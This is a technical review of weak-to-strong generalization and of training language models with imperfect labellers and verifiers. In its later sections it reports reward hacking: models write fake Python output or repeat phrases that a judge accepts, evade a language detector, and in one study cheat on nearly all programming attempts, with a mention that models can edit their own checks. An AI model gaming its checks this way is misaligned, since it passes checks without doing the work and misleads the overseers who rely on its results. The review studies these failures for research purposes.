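What a strong student fits first depends on its pretraining. An essay also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who only considers grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

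EleutherAI describes the same idea in terms of probability. The labels are better evidence for the teacher's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a strong prior towards the truth. For example, suppose a student's prior covers only two rules, "give the true label, with a 10 percent error rate" and "copy this teacher exactly", and makes the first a million times more likely. Under the first rule, a correct label has a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, while under the second, every label the teacher gives has a probability of 1. After 40 labels, of which 4 are wrong, the first rule is still about twice as likely as the second. After 50 labels, of which 5 are wrong, copying is about 11 times more likely.

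Real students follow a similar course when they are much larger than their teachers. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, these students' accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. A developer can't find that peak without correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out examples recovered 10 points less than stopping at the peak.

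Larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though larger networks can fit more complicated patterns. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a student can correct its teacher's errors in a simplified image task. Each image contains easy clues, hard clues or both. For example, a dog's face might be an easy clue and its tail a hard one. The teacher can only use easy clues, so it does no better than chance on images that show only a tail. But when an image shows both, the teacher uses the face to label it correctly, and the student can learn from that label that tails also mean "dog". With plenty of data, the student soon classifies nearly all new images correctly, while still disagreeing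 with some of the labels it trained on. In the experiments, training the student until it fitted every label left it about as inaccurate as the teacher.

### Inherited and filtered error

The simplest theory uses numerical labels, such as quality scores, and measures error by the average squared difference. The teacher's score is *f* + *e*, where *f* is the correct score and *e* is the teacher's error. The student's score is a weighted sum of the features it has learned to represent.

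When the student fits the teacher's scores, the teacher's error *e* splits into two parts. The *inherited* error is a weighted sum of the student's features, so the student reproduces it. The *filtered* error is uncorrelated with all of those features, so the best fit leaves it out. Because the two parts are uncorrelated, their average squares add up to the teacher's average squared error. If the student can represent *f* exactly, its only error is the inherited part, and its average squared error is lower than the teacher's by the average square of the filtered part.

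Suppose *x*₁ is +1 for a confidently worded answer and −1 for a hesitant one, while *x*₂ is +1 for an answer with an even number of letters and −1 for an odd number. Each value is equally common. The student can represent *x*₁, but *x*₂ is unrelated to anything it can represent. Here are two teachers:

| Teacher's score | Teacher's error | Inherited by the student | Filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
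| A: *f* + *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ | 1² + 2² = 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B: *f* + 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2² + 1² = 5 | 4 | 1 |

The teachers are equally accurate, but B's student has four times the error of A's. B's larger mistake is about wording, which the student can represent, so the student learns it. More labels wouldn't help, because these errors remain even with unlimited data.

In this example, the filtered error is also the average squared difference between the student's scores and its teacher's. Charikar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general version:

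student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The result requires that the student can represent the correct answer, and that any blend of two functions the student could learn is also one it could learn. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure disagreement.

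A developer can measure disagreement without correct labels, but the result lets them infer improvement from it only if the student can represent the correct answer. Suppose instead that the student misses a part of *f* that is unrelated to *x*₂, which adds 2 to its error. A's student then has an error of 3, and B's has an error of 6, which is worse than B's own 5. Yet B's student disagrees with B more than before (3 instead of 1), partly because it has missed something that B got right. Li and Cai use an example with the same figures, in which the teachers' average error is 5 and the student's is 3 or 6.

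### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best one

Choosing the most accurate teacher, or combining several to get the most accurate labels, can be wrong for a particular student. For example, a third teacher, C, whose score is *f* + 0.5*x*₁ + 3*x*₂, would have an error of 9.25, nearly twice that of B, but a student that can represent *f* would inherit an error of only 0.25.

The mixture of B's and C's scores that gives the most accurate labels is 84 percent B and 16 percent C. Its error is 4.84, slightly below B's. A student trained on this mixture has an error of about 3.1, compared with 0.25 for a student trained on C alone. Li and Cai subtract the error that a student would make even with correct labels. They prove that there is no limit to how large the remaining error can be when the mixture is chosen for label accuracy, relative to when it is chosen to train the best student.

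Their formulas cover students trained with squared error whose predictions change in proportion to the labels, such as a linear classifier on fixed features. The predictions of a fully fine-tuned language model don't change in proportion to the labels, so the formulas can't be used to choose its teacher. However, Burns and colleagues found that different kinds of errors affect language models differently, even when the labels are equally accurate.

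In one test, Burns and colleagues took the features that a GPT-4-family model computes for a set of science questions. The teachers were classifiers that could use only some of the features. The students could use all of them, so they could reproduce any teacher exactly. The students improved very little on their teachers. Burns and colleagues then made labels as accurate as the teachers' by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels, as the theory of random errors predicts.

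In another test, all the wrong labels were on the longest questions. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real model's mistakes. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

### Teachers that have learned a shortcut

A student can inherit errors that come from the teacher's own training data. If nearly all the photographs of cows in that data show pastures, the teacher may learn to recognize grass instead of cows. The link between cows and grass is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that holds in the data but isn't what the label is about.

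Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked when a student can still beat such a teacher. The teacher trained on one set of correctly labelled examples, then labelled a second, unlabelled set for the student. In each set, a minority of examples break the pattern, such as cows in a desert, and the size of this minority can differ between the two sets.

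In their theoretical model, teacher and student can both represent the correct answer, but the student represents the background more simply and so needs less data. If the minority makes up the same share of both sets, the student always beats its teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not beat its teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

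If the teacher has already trained on unbalanced photographs, trying to fix the problem by collecting a balanced unlabelled set therefore increases the difference between the shares and may reduce the student's advantage.

Liu and colleagues suggest training the student a second time, using only the examples it is most confident about and a penalty that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The developer doesn't need to know which photographs belong to the minority. Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten pairs of teachers and students and report consistent improvements. Their datasets included Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against both land and water backgrounds.

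The theory is about linear regression on idealized features, although its predictions were also checked on real classification tasks. The remedy depends on the student being right where it is confident. If a student has learned the shortcut thoroughly, it could be most confident about photographs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and the second round would then reinforce the mistake.

### Learning when to trust the teacher

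Another approach is to predict which of the teacher's labels are wrong and remove them. The teacher's stated confidence is a poor guide if it is also high for wrong labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the teacher's internal activity instead.

The teacher first answers questions from a dataset that has correct labels. A small network, the trust function, learns to predict from the teacher's final internal state whether each answer is right. The teacher then labels a different dataset, the trust function scores those labels, and the student trains on the highest-scoring ones. For comparison, other students train on the same number of labels, which are either teacher labels chosen without the trust function or correct labels.

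| Task | Teacher → student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Highest trust scores | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

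Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's score before training, whereas Burns and colleagues measured it from the teacher's score. The Qwen3 teacher scored 52.6 on the multiple-choice questions, and its largest student scored 79.4 before any training. By Burns and colleagues' measure, the student had already recovered 78 percent of the gap. Measured from its own starting score, the student recovered 87 percent after training on unfiltered labels and 101 percent after training on filtered ones.

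Students trained on filtered labels came close to those trained on correct labels in many settings but not all. On multiple-choice questions, there was no statistically significant difference for five of eight pairs of models, while filtered labels were better for one pair and worse for two. On chess, the two larger OLMo2 students scored far lower with filtered labels than with correct ones, but the smallest scored almost the same (37.4 against 37.7).

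The largest Qwen3 student did better on chess when trained on a weak model's labels than on correct ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter picked. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, that student scored 43.6, almost the same as with the teacher's moves and still above the 39.9 for correct labels on other puzzles. The filter tended to pick easier puzzles, but choosing puzzles of the same difficulty at random gave only 35.9, so easiness can't be the main reason. Some official answers were also not the strongest moves, according to a chess engine.

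The mathematics result is weaker evidence about filtering than it appears from the headline figures. About 31 percent of the labels that passed the filter were wrong, and unfiltered labels already gave the student most of the improvement it would have got from correct ones.

A trust function also needs correct labels from a related task. It worked when trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and used on another, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. And it needs access to the teacher's internal activity, which rules out human teachers. Someone could train a similar filter on what people write or how long they take to label, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

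### Correct labels for easy cases only

Leo Gao, who worked on the OpenAI study, distinguishes two problems. In the first, a developer has correct labels only for easy cases, such as 10,000 answers that many people have carefully checked, and needs the model to generalize to hard ones. In the second, the labels also cover hard cases but contain mistakes in unknown places, as ordinary human labels do. The study's main experiments combine the two. Gao thinks the first problem accounts for most of the difficulty, because solving it requires knowing which generalizations a model tends to make.

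If none of the 10,000 easy answers would fool a careful person, we can't tell from them whether the model has learned what is true or what such a person would believe, even if every label is correct.

Burns and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization separately, using only correct labels. Chess puzzles suit this test because each has a difficulty rating based on how often people solve it. Models trained on puzzles rated 800 or below did well on the full test set, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or above they did no better than the same models without that training, and sometimes slightly worse. When the training limit was 900 or 1,200, the benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or more, but performance on the hardest puzzles again suffered.

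The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues rated each example by the smallest model that could reliably get it right. They kept the number of training examples fixed. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, although large models trained only on easy ones often did well too. Labels that cover only easy cases can therefore limit accuracy, even if every label is correct.

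Results were more encouraging when GPT-4 rated the questions' difficulty and students trained on the easiest 30 or 50 percent. But GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context can make them easier for a small model. Some of the "easy" training questions may therefore have been hard, which would make generalization look better than it was.

A developer could try to filter out wrong labels by keeping only those the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the top 5 to 20 percent. This helped when only about 60 percent of the teacher's labels were correct, but stopped helping when 70 to 80 percent were, possibly because the confident labels cover easier cases, so the student gets more accurate labels but loses the hard examples.

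### Whether people's errors are easier to learn

A small model may be a misleading substitute for a human labeller. The GPT-4-family students had not been trained to predict smaller models' mistakes, and the larger students were worse at copying those mistakes. But language models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of common misconceptions and descriptions of what people believe. In the terms of the theory above, a student can probably represent much more of a person's error than of a small model's, so it would inherit more of the person's error.

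Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by stating the teacher's label in every question, so the student could copy its teacher by reading the prompt. On average, the student recovered 0.2 percent of the gap, compared with about 20 percent on the original tasks. With the confidence method, it recovered about 5 percent, compared with about 80 percent. Human errors are harder to predict than a label printed in the prompt, so this extreme case doesn't show what to expect from ordinary ratings.

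How far the analogy holds probably depends on why people make mistakes. A student should filter out a rater's careless errors, but it can easily learn the rater's preference for confident wording. The encouraging results with small teachers are weak evidence about preferences of that kind. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which children aged about eight would label data for the strongest models.

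Pretraining may also have given the students an unfair advantage, because the text probably included questions like those in the test, with good human answers. With just five examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as after fine-tuning on correct labels. In the discussion *openai superalignment weak to strong generalization*, a commenter argues that this advantage may account for much of the gap that students recovered. A model that knows more than any person could not have learned from human answers to questions that no person can answer. The experiment with AlexNet partly addresses the objection, because the DINO models were pretrained without class labels and still beat their teacher. But both DINO students recovered much less of the gap than the nearly 80 percent that the best method recovered on language tasks.

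*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* concedes that relying on this method for tasks nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization". EleutherAI likewise concludes that a developer would still need something more reliable than ordinary human labels to verify that the student had generalized as intended.

Even a student that passed such a check might not be safe to use as a reward model, because a model trained on its scores could learn to exploit its rare mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted people's choices, but didn't train another model on the scores.

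## What happens when training rewards a checker's mistakes

The number of labelling mistakes in a fixed dataset doesn't change during training. In reinforcement learning it can, because the model keeps writing new answers for the verifier to mark. If the verifier accepts some kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, so the verifier wrongly accepts more answers in the next batch. A verifier that accepts few wrong answers at the start could accept nearly all of them a few hundred updates later, even though its rules haven't changed.

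The same worry applies to human ratings, but verifiers are easier to study because researchers can introduce a known mistake into one and measure its effect on the model.

### One update with four answers

Many training methods that use verifiers compare several answers to the same question. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, gives each answer an *advantage*:

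*A* = (*r* − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Here *r* is the answer's own reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question about when a town was founded. Only answer A is correct, but the verifier also accepts answer B.

| Answer | Reward from a perfect verifier | Advantage | Reward from this verifier | Advantage |
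|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| B, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| C, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| D, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

The update now reinforces B as strongly as A, and it reinforces A less than it should. If A had been wrong too, and the verifier had rejected it, B's advantage would have been +1.73. If the verifier had accepted all four answers, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

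### Random mistakes and the factor J

As before, *a* is the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate. If the mistakes are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − *b* and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

which is the factor that multiplied *p*(*x*) in the noise equation. If a share *s* of the model's answers is correct, the average reward is *a* + *Js*. A correct answer is therefore *J*(1 − *s*) above the average, and a wrong one is *Js* below it. With a perfect verifier these gaps would be 1 − *s* and *s*, so random mistakes multiply both by *J*. For the labeller in the report's first table, *J* is about 0.74.

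Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does over many updates. In their simplest case, the share of wrong answers *p* changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is a positive constant that sets the speed of learning and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Nothing on the right except *J* can change sign, so *J* decides the direction. When it is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, and noise affects only how long this takes. At a *J* of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. When *J* is zero, correct and wrong answers earn the same on average and the model has no tendency to improve or get worse. When *J* is negative, wrong answers earn more and eventually take over. The formula also gives no change at *p*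 = 1, because a model that never produces a correct answer gives the verifier nothing to reward.

Rad and colleagues tested how a checker's mistakes affect training by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the test results. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
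|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning in the experiment matched the theory. The evidence that noise affects only the speed of learning is weaker, because the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates. Rad and colleagues say they don't know where these runs would have ended up. Their theory also assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the model settles at a point that depends on *J*, so a noisy verifier can lower the final accuracy however long training lasts.

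The two runs with a *J* of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but under that formula the verifier that never rejects a correct answer should do better. The standard deviation, *σ*, explains the result better. On a problem that the model solves 13 percent of the time, *σ* is 0.19 if the verifier rejects 70 percent of correct programs and 0.44 if it accepts 70 percent of wrong ones. Learning is therefore more than twice as fast with the verifier that rejects correct programs. On a problem that the model solves 87 percent of the time, the two values of *σ* swap. Random false positives may therefore be worse mainly on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

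### Training with flipped rewards

The best-known result on random mistakes comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and correct answers earned 0.

When rewards were reversed on 40 percent of problems, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with accurate rewards. The loss was small even though a 40 percent flip rate gives a *J* of only 0.2. At 50 percent, where *J* is zero, training failed.

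Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when only 30 percent of problems had reversed rewards, even though *J* was still 0.4, where the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's poor tolerance to weaker reasoning, since it also did worse than Qwen with accurate rewards.

It may also matter whether the flips affect single answers or whole groups of answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping 10 percent of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15 percent of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Lv and colleagues, however, expected flips to single answers to do little lasting harm.

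Lv and colleagues suspected that a wrong answer can still contain useful reasoning, and that rewarding it strengthens good habits. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases common in reasoning, such as "First I need to". Each phrase was worth 0.025 points, up to a maximum of 1. The model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21 percent, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer.

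The 72.02 percent is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from unreliable marks what was correct. A reward with no information about correctness did almost as well at its peak, so much of the improvement probably came from abilities the model already had.

Random rewards have also improved a model's accuracy, although in theory they have a *J* of zero and should do nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 don't transfer to the Llama and OLMo models.

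One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Another is that clipping, which limits the size of each update, happens to favour a style of reasoning that suits Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination isn't the whole explanation, because the effect depends on how well a model already handles the task. It found that random rewards also improved performance on some logic tasks. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

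### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

A model can't exploit random flips in a checker's verdicts, because no way of writing a wrong answer makes the checker more likely to accept it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, May 2026) reports a controlled test of mistakes that do depend on the answer.

The models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with three to six numbers in each. A program can calculate the correct result, so the researchers could track a model's true accuracy alongside the rewards it received. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 updates. In each update, the model answered 64 new questions four times. They then tested the models on 500 further questions, using a perfect verifier.

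Some of the planted mistakes were random. In others, the checker rejected correct answers because of a common piece of mathematical typesetting code, or accepted wrong answers because they were close to the right answer or contained a certain word.

| Planted mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
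| Rejects correct answers that use the typesetting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that don't use it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers less than 100% off | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | *20.6%* | *16.2%* |

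Egashira and colleagues group the results into delay, plateau and collapse. In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but ends up performing nearly as well as it would have with accurate rewards. They place random mistakes and systematic false negatives in this group. When the verifier rejected a format, the models stopped using it and went on learning. "Delay" understates the effect in some of these runs, since OLMo3 was still 13.5 points behind after training with half of its correct answers rejected.

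An extreme version of the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at the start included nearly all of them. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but more slowly than usual. False negatives can therefore change a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't want, even if accuracy recovers.

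In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but levels off early. The verifier that accepted close-enough answers was accepting almost every wrong answer by about the 50th update. Nearly all the answers in each group then earned the same reward, so their advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. In the "Certainly" case, the models started their responses with the word and still mostly reasoned correctly, but they had little incentive to improve. Training also contributed less to the 64.3 percent than it might seem, because the untrained Qwen3 model already scored 53.3 percent when the researchers made it choose more probable words.

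In a *collapse*, accuracy falls during training. The models wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result, as if they had run the code, rather than simply adding "python" to a normal solution. The verifier accepted this every time, so training reinforced a way of answering that was nearly always wrong. Qwen3 got 86.2 percent of questions right at least once in 16 attempts before training, but only 4.0 percent afterwards.

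The same general pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, three random seeds and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model.

### Why the starting error rate didn't predict the outcome

A word can do harm because of what tends to come with it. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would give to all the answers containing a given phrase. They call this average the phrase's *conditional advantage*. It is positive if answers with the phrase tend to be better than the model's other answers, and negative if they tend to be worse.

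They then trained OLMo3-7B many times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a different three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the model's answers before training. Here are four of them:

| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
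| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"To the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common, but rewarding the first led to a plateau and rewarding the second led to a collapse. Models naturally write "to the result" while adding numbers, so rewarding it encouraged something like normal working. The model rewarded for "reason step by" learned to repeat its instructions over and over instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rare enough to disappear as the model improved.

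Accepting fewer wrong answers at the start can make the outcome worse. When the verifier accepted near misses only above or only below the correct result, the range of accepted answers was half as wide, but the models, especially OLMo3, did worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided rule pushed models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

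The factor *J* has the same limitation. The earlier labeller accepts every true answer and every confidently worded false one. At first, a third of false answers are confidently worded, so *J* is 0.67 and the theory of random mistakes predicts steady learning. If the model learns to word all its false answers confidently, *a* rises to 1 and *J* falls to zero. Rad and colleagues' formula allows error rates to change over time, but it doesn't predict how a model will change them.

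The average reward for a mistake also has to be high enough for the model to learn it. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80 percent of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models didn't exploit the mistake at all, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a perfect verifier. At that rate, a correct answer received twice the average reward of a wrong one containing the word. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python", so that mistake had no effect on it.

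Using a perfect verifier for one update in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second update. Even then, the models usually kept the phrase that the flawed verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct working.

### How often real verifiers err

Egashira and colleagues planted simple mistakes in an otherwise perfect verifier, whereas real verifiers make many kinds at once. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements of these from the studies they reviewed. Three of the verifiers compare like this:

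| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The first two rows are for MATH-500 and come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The third comes from a different test, in which researchers had made the wrong answers artificially, so its rates aren't directly comparable.

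*Answer matchers* mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example by failing to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. On average, the matchers in one study rejected 7 to 14 percent of correct mathematics answers and 42 to 65 percent of correct answers to general science questions. Error rates depend heavily on the settings. Four configurations of common mathematics matchers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Matchers can also accept wrong answers. One configuration accepted any answer that was off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more.

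The reference answer may itself be wrong. In HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, 11 percent of the reference solutions had errors. A model can't cause these errors by changing how it writes, but it can learn the wrong answers. When researchers replaced 10 percent of reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Replacing all of them lowered accuracy by 9.8 points.

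*Software tests* tend to make the opposite mistake and pass wrong programs, because they check only some of what a program should do. Running 80 times as many tests on HumanEval lowered models' pass rates by up to 28.9 percent. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix problems in real software and tests check the fixes. An automated attacker searched for fixes that passed despite being known to be wrong, and found one for 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled. The share of ordinary wrong fixes that pass could be much lower.

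Better tests are hard to write automatically. When language models wrote tests to close such loopholes, 61.9 percent of the tests were defective and rejected the correct fix. Extended tests aren't always right either. On MBPP, another set of exercises, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong.

*Proof checkers* are the most reliable in a narrow sense. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, verifies that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. An audit of five sets of formal problems reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. The auditors had mechanically confirmed 398 of them.

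*Model judges* mostly err by accepting too much, although the reward model in the table is an exception. Some sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. In one study, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6 percent of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 percent. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting these responses.

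A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In one study, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model writing the answers became stronger. The judge had no reference answers to compare with, and the study didn't involve reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that testing a judge on an early model's answers could overstate the share of wrong answers it will catch later in training.

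### Training against real mistakes

Real checker mistakes have had both mild and severe effects. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, incomplete software tests raised rewards during training by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The model apparently didn't learn to exploit the gaps in the tests. In another, fixing an answer matcher's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.82 to 54.46 percent.

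Training against model judges failed more severely. One model ended up giving the same empty phrase in 94 percent of its outputs because the judge accepted it. With a different judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed. This can happen even if the judge's error rate isn't high, as long as the model can find an easily repeated response that the judge reliably accepts.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for known error rates. The first replaces the reward *r* with

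(*r* − *a*) / *J*

so that correct answers earn 1 on average and wrong ones earn 0. With the language-model judge in the table, an accepted answer would earn 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which would cancel this change. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the correction after that step. Egashira and colleagues describe its effect as essentially a change in learning rate, which can help if random mistakes have slowed training.

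The second correction needs only the false-negative rate. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training by sending about 10 percent of the matcher's rejections to a small model to recheck. When the matcher wrongly rejected certain formats, the correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 percent. It didn't help when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction on false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

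The evidence about training comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The trained models rarely have more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained models on long tasks with tools and measured the effect of verifier errors, although audits have found exploitable checks in such tasks. A model with more tools has more ways to pass a check without doing the work, and in some set-ups it can edit the check itself. In one experiment of this kind, the small model Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9 percent of its attempts by the end of training and solved only 1.2 percent of the programming problems.

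## Whether a trusted, independent labelling method removes the need for a second model

In the arithmetic experiments with planted mistakes, a perfect verifier was enough to raise both models' accuracy above 85 percent. Nobody had to train a reward model or a judge, because a short program can check an answer by adding the numbers. With an equally good way to mark factual answers, diagnoses or forecasts, it might seem pointless to train one model to imitate the marks and another to look for mistakes in them.

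### What makes a method trusted and independent

A labelling method is *trusted* if someone has established its accuracy separately from the labeller under test, on the kinds of case that matter. High average accuracy isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 0.6 percent of correct responses to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0 percent of those to the hardest quarter. A developer who tested this judge only on easy problems would have overestimated its accuracy on hard ones.

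A random test sample can miss rare cases. If one kind of example makes up a share *p* of the total, a sample of *n* contains none of that kind with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the share is one in 1,000, a sample of 500 misses that kind 61 percent of the time. The same factor appears in Li and Cai's formula for the error that remains when a developer uses randomly drawn trusted labels to choose between weaker labellers.

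A method is *independent* of a labeller if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Independence is separate from accuracy, so a less accurate method can catch more of the labeller's errors. Suppose a labeller wrongly approves 100 confidently worded false answers out of 1,000 and labels the rest correctly. A checking method that is 95 percent accurate, but makes all 50 of its mistakes on those same 100 answers, catches 50 of the labeller's errors. A method that is only 90 percent accurate, but makes its mistakes at random, catches about 90 of them, though it also raises about 90 false alarms on correct labels.

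### Four methods on hard cases

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to meeting both conditions. Its result doesn't depend on how persuasive an argument sounds, so it doesn't share the errors of people who judge by wording. But it only establishes that a proof fits its formal statement. Someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement, and if a language model does so, the model's misreadings carry over into the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers automatically before trying to prove them. Its precision was 84.5 percent, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong.

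The outcome of a forecast event is independent of the forecaster, provided that the forecast didn't influence the event. A single outcome is a noisy label, because an event with a 70 percent chance fails to happen 30 percent of the time. This error is random and averages out over many forecasts. Over 100 independent forecasts of 70 percent, the share that come true has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

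Somebody also has to record the outcome correctly. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano (2021) imagines a model that watches video of the past few days and predicts what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People label the data by answering questions about what happened. If someone blackmails Alice and hides it well, the labellers will answer questions about it wrongly. Although the outcome is independent of the model, the label is a person's account of it, and a model can learn to predict that account rather than the outcome.

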